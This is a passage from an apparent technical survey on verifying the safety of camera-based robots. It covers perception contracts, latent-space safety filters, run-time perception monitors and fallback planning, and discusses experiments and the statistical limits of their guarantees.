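To estimate the share of conforming readings to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, the algorithm draws n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²) images, a number that comes from a standard inequality. At 99% confidence, a margin of 1 percentage point takes about 23,000 images, and a margin of 0.1 points takes 2.3 million. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before the images are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same images, so a cautious engineer would test the finished contract on a fresh set.

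A contract starts from the true state, which a flying robot doesn't know. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) instead use an inverse contract, which takes the reading and returns a set that should contain the true state. They trained a neural network to output an ellipsoid around the likely position of a landing pad, penalizing it both for missing the true position and for making the ellipsoid large.

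In tests on a real quadcopter, the ellipsoid failed to contain the pad's true position in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter had to switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm square and 5 cm high. It landed safely with the inverse contract, while a baseline controller without it failed. However, the perception problem was mild. The pad carried a printed marker that ordinary software can locate, a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position, and most of the error came from poor synchronisation between the two.

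### Correcting perception during the drive

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses an inverse contract to correct the network's readings while a car is driving. For each reading, the software computes the set of states that could have produced it, picks the riskiest, and sends the controller the reading that perfect perception would give in that state. If a reading of 20 m in fog could come from any true distance between 12 and 22 m, the controller acts as if the car ahead were 12 m away.

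They prove that this keeps the car safe if the set always contains the true state and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for distance, since braking that suffices at 12 m also suffices at 20 m. It is doubtful for steering, because if the car may be near either edge of the lane, a command that keeps it in the lane at one edge can take it out at the other.

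The tests used adaptive cruise control with lane-keeping in the driving simulator CARLA. Three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73%) safe, and the original nine stayed safe. The corrected car took on average 2.8% longer to finish than a car with perfect perception, so its safety did not come from driving much more slowly.

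Miao and colleagues examined the logs of the 12 remaining failures and found that the true state had fallen outside the computed set in each. They had learned the sets from 5,000 samples, using a network that outputs a spread of answers instead of a single one. On new data, the sets contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If misses were independent, a run of 100 readings would almost certainly include at least one. Misses cluster, so a run without any is more likely than independence would imply, but some of the 33 successful runs probably also violated the theorem's assumption and still stayed safe.

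The failures also depended on the controller. In bad weather, the correction rescued 6 of 15 scenarios with the first controller, 12 of 15 with the second and all 15 with the third. The controllers differ only in how they steer, and all three were tested with the same networks and learned sets. Different steering takes the car into different states, and in some of these the sets were wrong. An engineer who confirms conformance with one controller therefore has to check it again with another.

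### Calibrated bounds for each region

Geng and colleagues establish statistically, with a known confidence, that the network conforms, rather than assuming it does. Because perception errors often depend on where the system is, they use conformal prediction to set a separate error bound for each region of the state space, much as Suganda and Hu do for their follower robot. The regions' permitted failure probabilities add up to 5%, so all errors in a new run stay within their bounds with at least 95% probability. Reachability analysis then computes all states the system can reach under these bounds, and the real run stays inside this set with at least the same probability.

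A search algorithm chooses the boundaries and divides the 5% among the regions so that the bounds are tight where the system spends most of its time, especially early in the run, because early uncertainty grows. The robot never uses the bounds, so they don't alter its path or cause closed-loop distribution shift.

They compared it on two simulated systems with an established method that lets the bound vary with time instead of position. The first system was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The second was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using lidar. The table shows the setting with the smallest reachable set for each method.

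| System | Bounds vary with | Total size of reachable sets | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | position (7 regions) | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 h |
| Mountain Car | time | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 h |
| Racing car | position (9 regions) | 2.46 m² | 97.5% | 213 h |
| Racing car | time | 2.47 m² | 94.6% | 196 h |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets shrank by about a fifth, but the computation took five times as long. For the racing car, the sets were nearly the same size. The proven distance to the nearest wall was about 21 cm, compared with at most 20 cm for the time-based method, and more of the test runs stayed within the bounds.

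The computing time comes from branching. When the set of possible states overlaps two regions, or contains states that call for opposite steering commands, the analysis has to follow each case separately. Geng and colleagues limit the number of branches by merging similar ones. For a racing car run of 50 steps, or five seconds of driving, the analysis with at most 25 branches took 49 hours and proved a distance of only 9 cm to the wall. With 100 branches, it took 109 hours and proved the full 21 cm.

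The 95% figure holds only for new runs that come from the same source as the recorded ones and use the same controller. Even then, one run in 20 may leave the computed set.

### Proved correctness, sampled conformance

The weak point of all these methods is the link between the surrogate and real images. Hsieh and colleagues concede that a formal proof of this link is "well beyond available verification techniques". Testing a sample of images can show that violations are rare but cannot rule them out. If all of 23,000 test images conform, the engineer can be 99% confident that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 images do not. At that rate, a camera that delivers ten images per second could produce a violation about every eight minutes.

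Even this figure applies only to the sampled conditions. In most of the studies, these came from a simulator with a short list of roads and weather conditions, so a contract for "every environment" covers only the environments on that list.

Defenders of the approach can reply that it isolates the unproven assumption. A contract gives the engineer a limit on the error, in metres and degrees, for every state. She can test this limit on single labelled images without driving the vehicle, whereas a failed test drive without a contract shows only that something in the system went wrong. She can also see where the limit does not hold, as in the maps of Hsieh and colleagues, the low sun in the landing study and the 12 logs that Miao and colleagues examined. If she retrains the network, the proof of correctness still stands and she only has to repeat the conformance tests.

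This argument strongly supports using contracts to direct testing and define the operating domain. It gives weaker support to the claim that a particular robot is safe, because the proof adds no evidence about the images. A team that proves correctness but tests conformance on only a few hundred easy images has little reason to trust the robot.

Missed obstacles are as much a problem for contracts as for error bounds. Suppose the corridor robot's network sometimes reports "no chair" when a chair stands 1 m ahead. Conformance requires M(x) to include that reading in that state, but then correctness fails because a controller that receives it drives on. No contract can meet both conditions unless the engineer either excludes the circumstances in which the network misses chairs or makes the robot creep whenever it detects no obstacle.

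## Can a robot learn what is unsafe directly from images?

A robot can learn from labelled recordings which situations lead to accidents, and it can often steer away in time. A latent safety filter does this using the compressed internal representation of a learned world model instead of physical states. It needs no equations of motion, camera formula or detector to locate obstacles, but its dynamics, failure set and value function are all estimates.

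### From recordings to a filter

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) performs reachability analysis inside a world model. To build a safety filter this way for the corridor robot, an engineer first records the image and command at every step of many drives, then trains the world model on these recordings. The model's encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers z, the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next z from the current one and a command. This training needs no physical coordinates, because the next recorded image supplies the correct answer for each prediction.

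Next, she labels the images that show a failure, such as the bumper touching the chair, and trains a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failures. It replaces the distance function l(x) of ordinary reachability analysis. Like distance, the classifier gives no warning of a collision that has become unavoidable, so she also needs a value function:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over commands of V(z′) },

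where z′ is the latent state that the transition model predicts. This is the same backward calculation as on a grid, but the latent state has 544 numbers even in the simplest test, far too many for a grid. Nakamura and colleagues therefore approximate V by reinforcement learning. The software starts from the latent states of recorded images, tries out commands in the world model for up to 25 steps, and adjusts a network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree. The robot doesn't have to crash during this stage. Where the transition model gives a spread of predictions, the method averages over them instead of assuming the worst.

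On the robot, the filter encodes the current image and predicts the latent state that the planner's command would produce. If the value of that state is at or below a small threshold, a learned fallback policy takes over.

This calculation does not use the unknown sensor map, because failures, motion and values are all defined on encoded images. However, the filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the recordings have to include some failures.

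### Results in navigation and manipulation

The navigation test used a simulated car that drove at a constant 1 m/s and had to steer around a round obstacle. The training data were 2,000 drives with random commands, and the networks received images and the car's heading. Because the car has only three state variables, Nakamura and colleagues could compute the exact value function on a grid for comparison. The latent filter classified 97.6% of states correctly, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter that received the true state. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the latent filter's fallback policy avoided it in 240, and the other filter's policy avoided it in 246.

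Working from images therefore reduced performance only slightly here, but the obstacle was always in the same place, so the networks did not have to recognise one somewhere new, which is the corridor robot's main problem. The training data also included recordings of every kind of command. When the team removed all right turns from the data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a collision.

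The other tests involve manipulation, where failures are hard to express as distances. A simulated robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It knocked at least one over in 36% of 50 runs without the filter and in 20% with it. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28.

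In a test on real hardware, a robot arm lifted an open bag of sweets. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills were only one sweet each. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the filter could be anywhere from 8% to 55%.

The encoder in the hardware test was DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network pretrained by other researchers. The filter also prevented spills with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of bag from another brand, which were stiffer and held sweets of a different weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 recognised the new bags as similar but that the transition model, trained on 1,300 recordings of one kind of bag, could not predict how they would move.

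### Safe and unsafe scenes with the same representation

An encoder may miss a chair, as a detector can, by giving the same encoding z to a clear corridor and to one with a chair in it. Every function of z then has the same value in both corridors, including the learned value function and the latent barrier functions that some researchers use instead.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests how much this matters in a simulated navigation task. A planner steers a ball through a maze in which one block is in a different place in each episode. The networks receive the ball's position and speed directly, but only the images show the block, so the block is a good stand-in for the unexpected chair.

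The team compared three ways of using the safety labels: training a classifier on the representation of an unchanged world model, adding the labels to the training of the world model itself, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. Conformal calibration set each threshold so that the filter accepted about 2% of hazardous commands. The team also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same command was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

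| | Unchanged world model | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in which the filter decided both scenes correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe commands refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached (72% without a filter) | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The overlap measures how conservative a filter must be with a given representation. Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and similar commands into cells. The overlap is the share of safe recorded commands that lie in a cell with at least one hazardous command. If a cell contains 40 safe commands and one hazardous one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell can avoid the hazard only by refusing all 41. A filter of this kind that accepts no recorded hazard must therefore refuse at least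 that share of the safe recorded commands.

The trained filters refuse far fewer safe commands than the overlap would suggest, because they can also distinguish cases within a cell. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many groups of latent states, it fell to 84–86% for the unchanged world model and to 37% for the separate encoder, so it is more useful for comparing representations than as an absolute figure.

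All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards, averaged over walls and blocks. But the filter on the unchanged world model accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block, because its representation left out the block almost entirely. Engineers concerned with unexpected obstacles therefore have to calibrate the filter on hazards that such obstacles cause.

In complete runs, the separate encoder reduced the share of episodes ending in contact with the block from 11% to 1%, and with a wall from 37% to 6%. The other two filters allowed fewer wall contacts, but mostly by stopping the ball before it reached its goal. These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration used random commands instead of the planner's, so the 2% bound does not strictly apply to the complete runs.

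A separate encoder can recover what the world model's encoder has dropped, but not what the camera never recorded, such as a chair behind a corner.

### When a proof in the representation holds for the real robot

Suppose an engineer has proved that her filter keeps a latent barrier function φ(z) from becoming negative in the world model. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz and colleagues work out what this implies for the true safety margin h(x), which is negative when the physical state x is unsafe. Their theorem gives

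h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·γ/α + D̄).

The term L·γ/α accounts for model error, where γ is the largest mismatch between the representation's actual and predicted motion, L is the steepest slope of φ, and α is the rate in the barrier condition. The fiber defect, D(z), accounts for lost information. For each z, the engineer picks a reference state for which φ does not overstate the true safety. D(z) is the largest drop in h from that state to any reachable physical state with the same z, and D̄ is the largest value of D(z).

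The lower limit on h is negative, so a proof that uses only the representation still permits unsafe states. To exclude them, the engineer has to lower φ by L·γ/α + D̄ and check that the barrier condition still holds at the new boundary. Suppose model error adds 0.2 m to the corridor robot's margin, and chairs 2 m and 1.2 m away can share a representation at the same speed. The 0.8 m difference between the chairs brings the extra margin to 1 m. If a corridor that is clear for 5 m can share a representation with one in which a chair touches the bumper, the margin exceeds 5 m and the robot can't move.

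For some representations, no finite margin is enough. A standard exercise in control theory is to balance a pole on a moving cart. If the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and how fast that angle changes, the representation omits the cart's position on its 4 m track. Mootz and colleagues simulated two runs that started with the same pole angle. One cart began at rest in the middle of the track, and the other began 1.5 m to one side, moving at 0.5 m/s. The representations and commands were identical throughout, yet the first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 s and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 s. A monitor that received only the representation and the commands could not have told the two runs apart. The encoder's omission also did not make the world model's predictions any worse.

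A certificate can provably be impossible when the missing quantity does not affect the representation, grows on its own and can reduce safety without limit. If differences in the missing quantity shrink to zero on their own and the forces that drive it are bounded, the extra margin is finite. For linear systems, under some further conditions, an exact criterion determines which representations allow a certificate.

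They also trained 30 pairs of encoders for the cart. One encoder in each pair had the extra task of keeping the cart's position readable from z. On a scale where h is 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at its ends, the median estimated defect was 0.80 without this task and 0.03 with it. After subtracting all margins, the certificate still covered some states for 29 of the 30 encoders with the task, but for none of the 29 usable encoders without it. This difference did not show up in the estimated model error or in driving tests, where 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track.

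These encoders received the cart's physical state instead of images, and the margins are estimates from samples, so the experiment doesn't guarantee safety with camera images. It does suggest that engineers should explicitly train the encoder to keep safety information. But in the maze, adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, so engineers also have to check whether the trained model retains that information.

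### Wrong predictions and unfamiliar situations

Even if the representation contains everything relevant, the transition model may predict the wrong future. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car enters an unsafe region that is missing from the world model's training data. The model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions gives wrong values with high confidence.

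Their repair uses an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next latent state. Where the recordings are sparse, the networks tend to disagree. The method measures this disagreement as a number u, separates it from ordinary randomness, and replaces the failure classifier with

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. A prediction with u above the threshold ε now counts as a failure, so the value function leads the robot away from unfamiliar situations in advance. If even the fallback command leads to too much disagreement, the robot can halt.

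| Test | Kind of task | Earlier latent filter | With the uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car: unsafe states classified as safe | navigation | 30% | 5% |
| Simulated car: 181 difficult starts without a collision | navigation | 63% | 82% |
| Simulated arm pulling a block from a stack: failures | manipulation | 30% | 20% |
| Real arm at a Jenga tower: failures in 50 replayed accidents | manipulation | 82% | 8% |

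The gain is largest when data are scarce. The car's training data included 1,000 careful drives but only 50 random ones. With 500 random drives, the two filters were equally accurate. The uncertainty term also makes a robot more hesitant, and the share of unfinished runs in the block task rose from 1% to 8%. In the car test, the team used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the test area, so the car result does not come from images alone.

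Conformal calibration sets ε using held-out recordings of familiar situations. This limits how often a familiar situation triggers an alarm, but it can't estimate how many unfamiliar ones go undetected, because the calibration set contains none. In another version of the car test, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe from 5% to 56%.

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) put a simulated car on a slippery patch where it travelled 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. The ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A rival method that checks whether the value function matches its training target also reacted too late, because the value function and the target both came from the same wrong world model.

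Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's error directly, as the distance between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image. They use adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts its margins during operation, to turn recent errors into a radius around the predicted state. The filter uses the lowest value of V within that radius. On the slippery patch, the error rose immediately and the car turned away in time.

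The team replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, and delayed the images by ten frames, or two thirds of a second. Their filter prevented twice as many failures as the strongest rival. In simulated manipulation with similar disturbances, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures but often stalled.

The accompanying theorem limits how often the prediction error can exceed the radius. For a 10 s run with the hardware test's settings, it gives a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than about 56% of the steps. This bound is very loose, and it covers prediction errors, not accidents. The filter also cannot respond until an error shows up in an image. If the encoder drops the chair from every image, prediction and observation agree, so the radius stays small.

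### Guarantee or heuristic

Supporters can argue that a latent safety filter has the same structure as a proven one, and would have the same guarantee if its world model, classifier and value function were exact and its representation lost nothing relevant to safety. An engineer can also test the finished filter as a whole, even if its parts contain errors. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) describes a method for learned filters in general. The engineer draws random starting states from the set that the filter treats as safe, simulates a run from each and counts the failures. If the 250 starting states in the car test had been drawn this way, 10 failures would show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is below about 8%. Hu's own tests use a simulated car and pedestrian, not camera images, but he suggests that the approach could extend to latent filters.

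The filters can be called heuristics largely because their developers acknowledge limits to their safety assurances. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfectly solved value function would give an assurance only with respect to the training data. They add that their implementation lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the value function can combine. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical assurance only for the component that detects unfamiliar predictions. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

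The second reading fits the present evidence better. The theorems are sound, but they limit false alarms, average acceptance of hazards or prediction errors, not how often a real robot will hit a chair. The filters are still strong heuristics, and they prevented between a third and nine tenths of the failures in most of the tests above. They are most useful for hazards that nobody can define as a distance, such as a spill. An engineer can define exactly what counts as hitting a chair in a corridor, but it remains unclear whether the encoder retains the information needed to detect the chair.

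## Can a robot detect that its perception is failing?

A robot can detect some perception failures while it drives by using a run-time monitor, a component that checks whether perception is reliable. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot can switch to a simpler behaviour, called the fallback, such as stopping. The monitor has to raise the alarm early enough for the fallback to work, without so many false alarms that the robot is no longer useful.

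### Unfamiliar, wrong or dangerous

Some monitors check whether an image is unlike the training images, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. Others estimate whether the network's output is wrong, and a few predict whether that error would make the robot fail. For the corridor robot, these three questions can have different answers.

| Situation | Is the image unfamiliar? | Is the estimate wrong? | Does the robot collide? |
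|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly locates a chair of a new design | yes | no | no |
| The network misses an ordinary chair in the robot's path | no | yes | yes |
| The network misses an ordinary chair against the wall | no | yes | no |
| The network correctly locates an ordinary chair, but the floor is more slippery than the planner assumes | no | no | yes |

A monitor for unfamiliar images would stop the robot needlessly for the new chair and raise no alarm for the missed one.

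Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tested a drone that avoids obstacles using depth images and found mismatches in both directions between unfamiliar inputs and poor flying. In one simulated test, changing the number of obstacles barely affected how well the drone flew, but two standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs still flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets. In another test, a fan blew at a real drone at up to about 5 m/s and made it fly worse. Wind doesn't show up in a depth image, so no detector that relies on the network's response to that image could have noticed it.

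### Ensembles, distances and consistency checks

An ensemble can also monitor perception directly, by raising an alarm when its networks' answers diverge. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on the simulated taxiing aircraft, with five versions of TaxiNet trained from different random starting weights. All five confidently gave wrong answers in some positions, and their answers diverged in others where the aircraft was in no danger.

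If the network assigns labels, a simpler monitor can raise an alarm when the probability of the most likely label is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this probability measures doubt about which known label fits best, not whether any of them fits. A network trained only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars. An ordinary but ambiguous image can also cause a false alarm.

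Distance-based detectors use the network's features, which are the numbers in its last internal layer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

d² = min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the feature vector of the new image, μ is the average feature vector of a class, and Σ describes how the features vary in the training data. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training images hardly vary. But the distance can only reflect differences that the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so the detector rated a random dog as less familiar than a random training-class image only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

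A consistency check compares estimates that should agree. Suppose the corridor robot's network estimates that a chair is 2 m ahead, and the wheel sensors then measure 0.1 m of forward travel. The network's next estimate should be about 1.9 m. If it is 2.6 m, at least one of the measurements is wrong. The robot can also compare estimates from a camera and a lidar.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) note in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that consistency checks can provably detect faults in some settings, but only after the engineer has decided how large an error counts as a fault. Consistent estimates can also be wrong. If the network misses a chair in every image, its estimates will agree over time, and the camera and lidar may both miss a glass table.

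### Labelling images by where they lead

Chakraborty and colleagues built a monitor that predicts whether the whole system will fail, which for the taxiing aircraft means leaving the runway. They used a flight simulator to render the camera image for about a million combinations of position, heading, time of day and cloud cover. They then ran each image through TaxiNet and the steering law to get the resulting steering command. These samples describe the closed-loop behaviour without a formula for how the camera image depends on those conditions.

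Because the controller now fixes the command in every state, the reachability analysis no longer looks for the best one. The value function is

V(x) = the smallest l along the path that this controller produces from x,

where l is the distance to the edge of the runway, negative beyond it. The backward reachable tube therefore contains every state from which this controller takes the aircraft off the runway within 10 s, even if a better controller could have kept it on.

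Time of day and cloud cover add two variables to the aircraft's three, so the team replaced the grid with DeepReach, a method that trains a neural network to satisfy the reachability equation at sampled points. The computation took about 15 hours, most of it for rendering images and running TaxiNet on them, while a grid would have taken about 19 hours. Simulating a separate run from each of a million states, at 6 s per run, would have taken an estimated 70 days.

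The tubes also helped the team find the causes of failures. On one runway in the morning, TaxiNet misidentified a side marking as the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same starting state. From another starting state, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but left the runway at night because darkness hid the centreline.

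The team then used the tube to label images automatically. An image is labelled a failure if the aircraft's state in that image lies inside the tube, and safe otherwise. They trained a classifier on 240,000 labelled images from three runways, in the morning and at night, under clear and overcast skies. At run time the classifier receives only the current camera image and estimates the probability that the aircraft will leave the runway. The tube is itself a learned approximation, so some of the labels may be wrong.

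Labelling images by the size of TaxiNet's error would have produced a different monitor. The aircraft recovered from some states where the error was large, and left the runway from others where it was small. Raising or lowering the error threshold did not solve this problem.

### Recall, accuracy and yellow lines

The classifier raises an alarm when its estimated probability of failure reaches a threshold, which Chakraborty and colleagues first set at 50%. They then applied conformal prediction to held-out failure images to find a threshold that would flag at least 99.5% of new failure images from the same source. This lowered the threshold to 1.9%.

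They tested both thresholds in the evening, a time of day missing from the training data. In the table, recall is the share of failure images that the monitor flags, and accuracy is the share of all images that it classifies correctly. Each pair of figures gives the results for clear and overcast skies.

| Runway | Recall before calibration | Recall after | Accuracy before calibration | Accuracy after |
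|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County | 98.8 / 96.5% | 99.5 / 98.3% | 95.3 / 96.9% | 90.5 / 94.8% |
| Atlanta | 99.4 / 99.2% | 99.9 / 99.8% | 97.5 / 98.8% | 94.3 / 97.9% |
| Eielson | 98.1 / 97.7% | 99.2 / 98.7% | 99.1 / 99.0% | 98.8 / 98.9% |
| Newark (not in training) | 95.3 / 96.7% | 98.1 / 98.8% | 94.9 / 95.0% | 89.0 / 91.1% |
| San Francisco (not in training) | 99.4 / 99.7% | 99.9 / 99.9% | 84.8 / 82.1% | 72.3 / 70.1% |
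| Mean | 98.0% | 99.2% | 94.3% | 89.8% |

Calibration reduced the average share of failure images missed from 2% to 0.8%, still above the intended 0.5%. The paper's text gives a recall of at least 99.5% on the training runways, but its figures for Grant County under overcast skies and for Eielson are lower. The theorem doesn't cover these tests, because evening images are not exchangeable with morning and night images. Adding images from the test conditions to the calibration set raised average recall to 99.5% but lowered accuracy to 87.3%.

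At San Francisco, the calibrated monitor missed almost no perception failures but raised false alarms on more than a quarter of the images. These images came from states spread over the whole runway, so the share with false alarms could be lower on a normal run.

The monitor's mistakes were concentrated near the edge of the tube, where two almost identical images can have different labels. A more worrying failure occurred on a test runway with yellow lines. The lines caused TaxiNet to fail, and the monitor predicted these failures poorly. It had learned the visual patterns that led to failure in its training data, but neither its training runways nor TaxiNet's had yellow lines.

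### What the fallback achieved

Chakraborty and colleagues tried two fallbacks. One replaced TaxiNet's estimates with noisy position and heading measurements, which they assumed would come from a sensor such as GPS, and kept the same steering law. This made the tube much smaller. The other slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s for every flagged image and returned control to TaxiNet once an image appeared safe. This shrank the tube from 25.75% to 14.83% of the examined states, a reduction of 42%.

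*Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023), an earlier version of the work, used the same slowing rule with an uncalibrated classifier whose recall was between 90% and 97%. In that version, the tube shrank only to 18.24%. The later version's better recall may explain much of the difference, though the two versions also computed their tubes differently.

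The slowing rule decelerates the aircraft by only 0.25 m/s² at 25 images per second, the rate at which the complete system ran. An aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s would need 20 s and 50 m to stop, so even a correct alarm may come too late if the aircraft is near the edge of the runway.

The team also used the failure images to retrain TaxiNet. This reduced the tube's volume by 20% but made some previously safe states unsafe. On another runway, the aircraft still failed with the retrained TaxiNet where a second runway merged from the right. Retraining also changes which images lead to failure, so the engineer has to compute a new tube and retrain the monitor.

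### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a monitor checks 25 images per second and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. If these errors are independent, the robot makes a needless stop every 40 s on average, or 90 per hour. Limiting needless stops to an average of one per eight-hour shift would require a false alarm rate of one in 720,000 images.

False alarms usually cluster, just as missed detections do. If each false alarm lasts for 25 images, the same 0.1% rate causes a stop about every 17 minutes instead of every 40 s. However, clustering makes it less effective to require three alarms in a row before stopping. That rule would reduce needless stops to about one in 460 days if errors were independent, but nearly every 25-image cluster would still stop the robot. Waiting for two more images also delays each stop by 0.08 s, in which the corridor robot travels 0.12 m.

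Real faults may be so rare that false alarms far outnumber them. If a fault occurs once every 100 hours, a robot that processes 25 images per second will process 9 million images between faults, and a monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 will flag 9,000 of them. Developers then have a strong reason to delay or suppress the robot's response to alarms, as Uber did before the Tempe accident.

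The monitor's misses also cluster. Even a monitor with 99.5% recall may miss all 50 images in a dangerous 2 s approach if yellow lines cause it to fail.

### A fallback that is still possible when the alarm comes

A fallback must bring the robot to a safe state that it can still reach when the alarm comes, using only information that is still reliable. Standing still is usually safe for the corridor robot, which can brake without its camera. A drone can't safely switch off its motors in flight, and even a controlled descent is dangerous above a busy road.

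Sinha and colleagues make this precise with a recovery set, a set of safe states within which a simple policy can keep the robot under any disturbance, without using the learned perception. For a drone, it could be all states in which the drone is on a field with its motors off. For an aircraft on a runway, it could be all states in which the aircraft has stopped.

To keep this set within reach, they use model predictive control, in which the robot plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command, and then plans again. At each step their controller computes two plans:

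- The normal plan pursues the task using the network's estimates.
- The fallback plan leads to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, using only the reliable sensors. It must work for every disturbance in a known range and every perception error up to a chosen bound.

Both plans must start with the same command. If the monitor raises an alarm after that command, the robot continues with the fallback plan from the previous step. It has already carried out that plan's first command, and it computed the plan before the fault, when the estimate was still within the bound. If no alarm comes, the robot carries out only commands that leave a new fallback plan available.

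Suppose the corridor robot's error bound is 0.2 m and it plans 25 times per second. At 1.5 m/s it travels 0.06 m during the shared first command, and then needs 1.2 m to react and stop. It may continue at full speed only if the estimated distance to the nearest obstacle is at least 1.46 m. A larger error bound would make it slow down earlier, while a smaller one would cause more of the network's errors to count as faults and trigger stops.

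Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a simulated drone that had to fly over a strip of ground where landing was forbidden. Their controller first slowed the drone and kept it able to land on the near side. The drone crossed only after the controller found a path that allowed a landing on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a landing place only after the drone's vision had failed, landed it in the forbidden strip. The simulation used a perfect monitor, so the comparison shows the benefit of planning ahead but does not test failure detection.

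### Calibrating the alarm for a whole run

The safety proof requires the monitor to raise an alarm by the time the perception error first exceeds the bound. Sinha and colleagues therefore calibrate the monitor on whole runs. They record runs with known true states, find the first fault in each, and note the monitor's score at that moment. Each run contributes at most one score, so dependence between successive images does not invalidate the calibration. Dixit and colleagues avoid the same problem by using a single score per room.

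The threshold is a score that all but a chosen share δ of these first faults reach. With m faulty runs in the calibration set, the probability that a new fault goes undetected is at most

δ + 1/(m + 1) + (a term for the change in conditions since calibration).

If conditions stay the same and the calibration runs use the same controller with a perfect monitor, the last term is zero. A total of 5% then requires at least 20 faulty runs, and 0.1% requires at least 1,000. This approach requires collecting examples of faults first, but it limits missed faults, whereas Seo and colleagues' calibration on familiar recordings limits false alarms.

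The bound holds for any score, however poor, but a score unrelated to the perception error would lead to a low threshold and many false alarms.

Sinha and colleagues tested an aircraft taxiing in the same flight simulator. They trained its network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it at night and in rain and snow. In 20 illustrative runs without a monitor, rain began after 20 s, and the aircraft left the runway every time. They defined a fault as an error of more than 1.3 m in position or 7° in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, usually less accurately if the image is unlike its training data.

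They calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting, and even a 5% bound produced almost no false alarms. With a 10% bound, no aircraft left the runway. Without the fallback, more than 80% of the stopped runs would have ended off the runway.

These are good results for a simple score, but the calibration and test runs used the same kinds of weather. In an unfamiliar setting, the last term in the bound is no longer zero, and Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. The proof also assumes that the remaining sensors are always accurate. Once the fallback starts, the method cannot return to normal operation.

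To apply the method to the corridor robot's missed chair, the engineer should use a fallback plan that only brakes, because a plan that steers around mapped obstacles could drive the robot into a chair missing from the map. The engineer can define a fault as any image in which perception misses an obstacle in the robot's path within 1.5 m. An alarm at the first such image leaves enough room to stop. Calibration requires many recorded misses of this kind, and they must resemble the misses that will happen in use.

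### Judging the robot by its results

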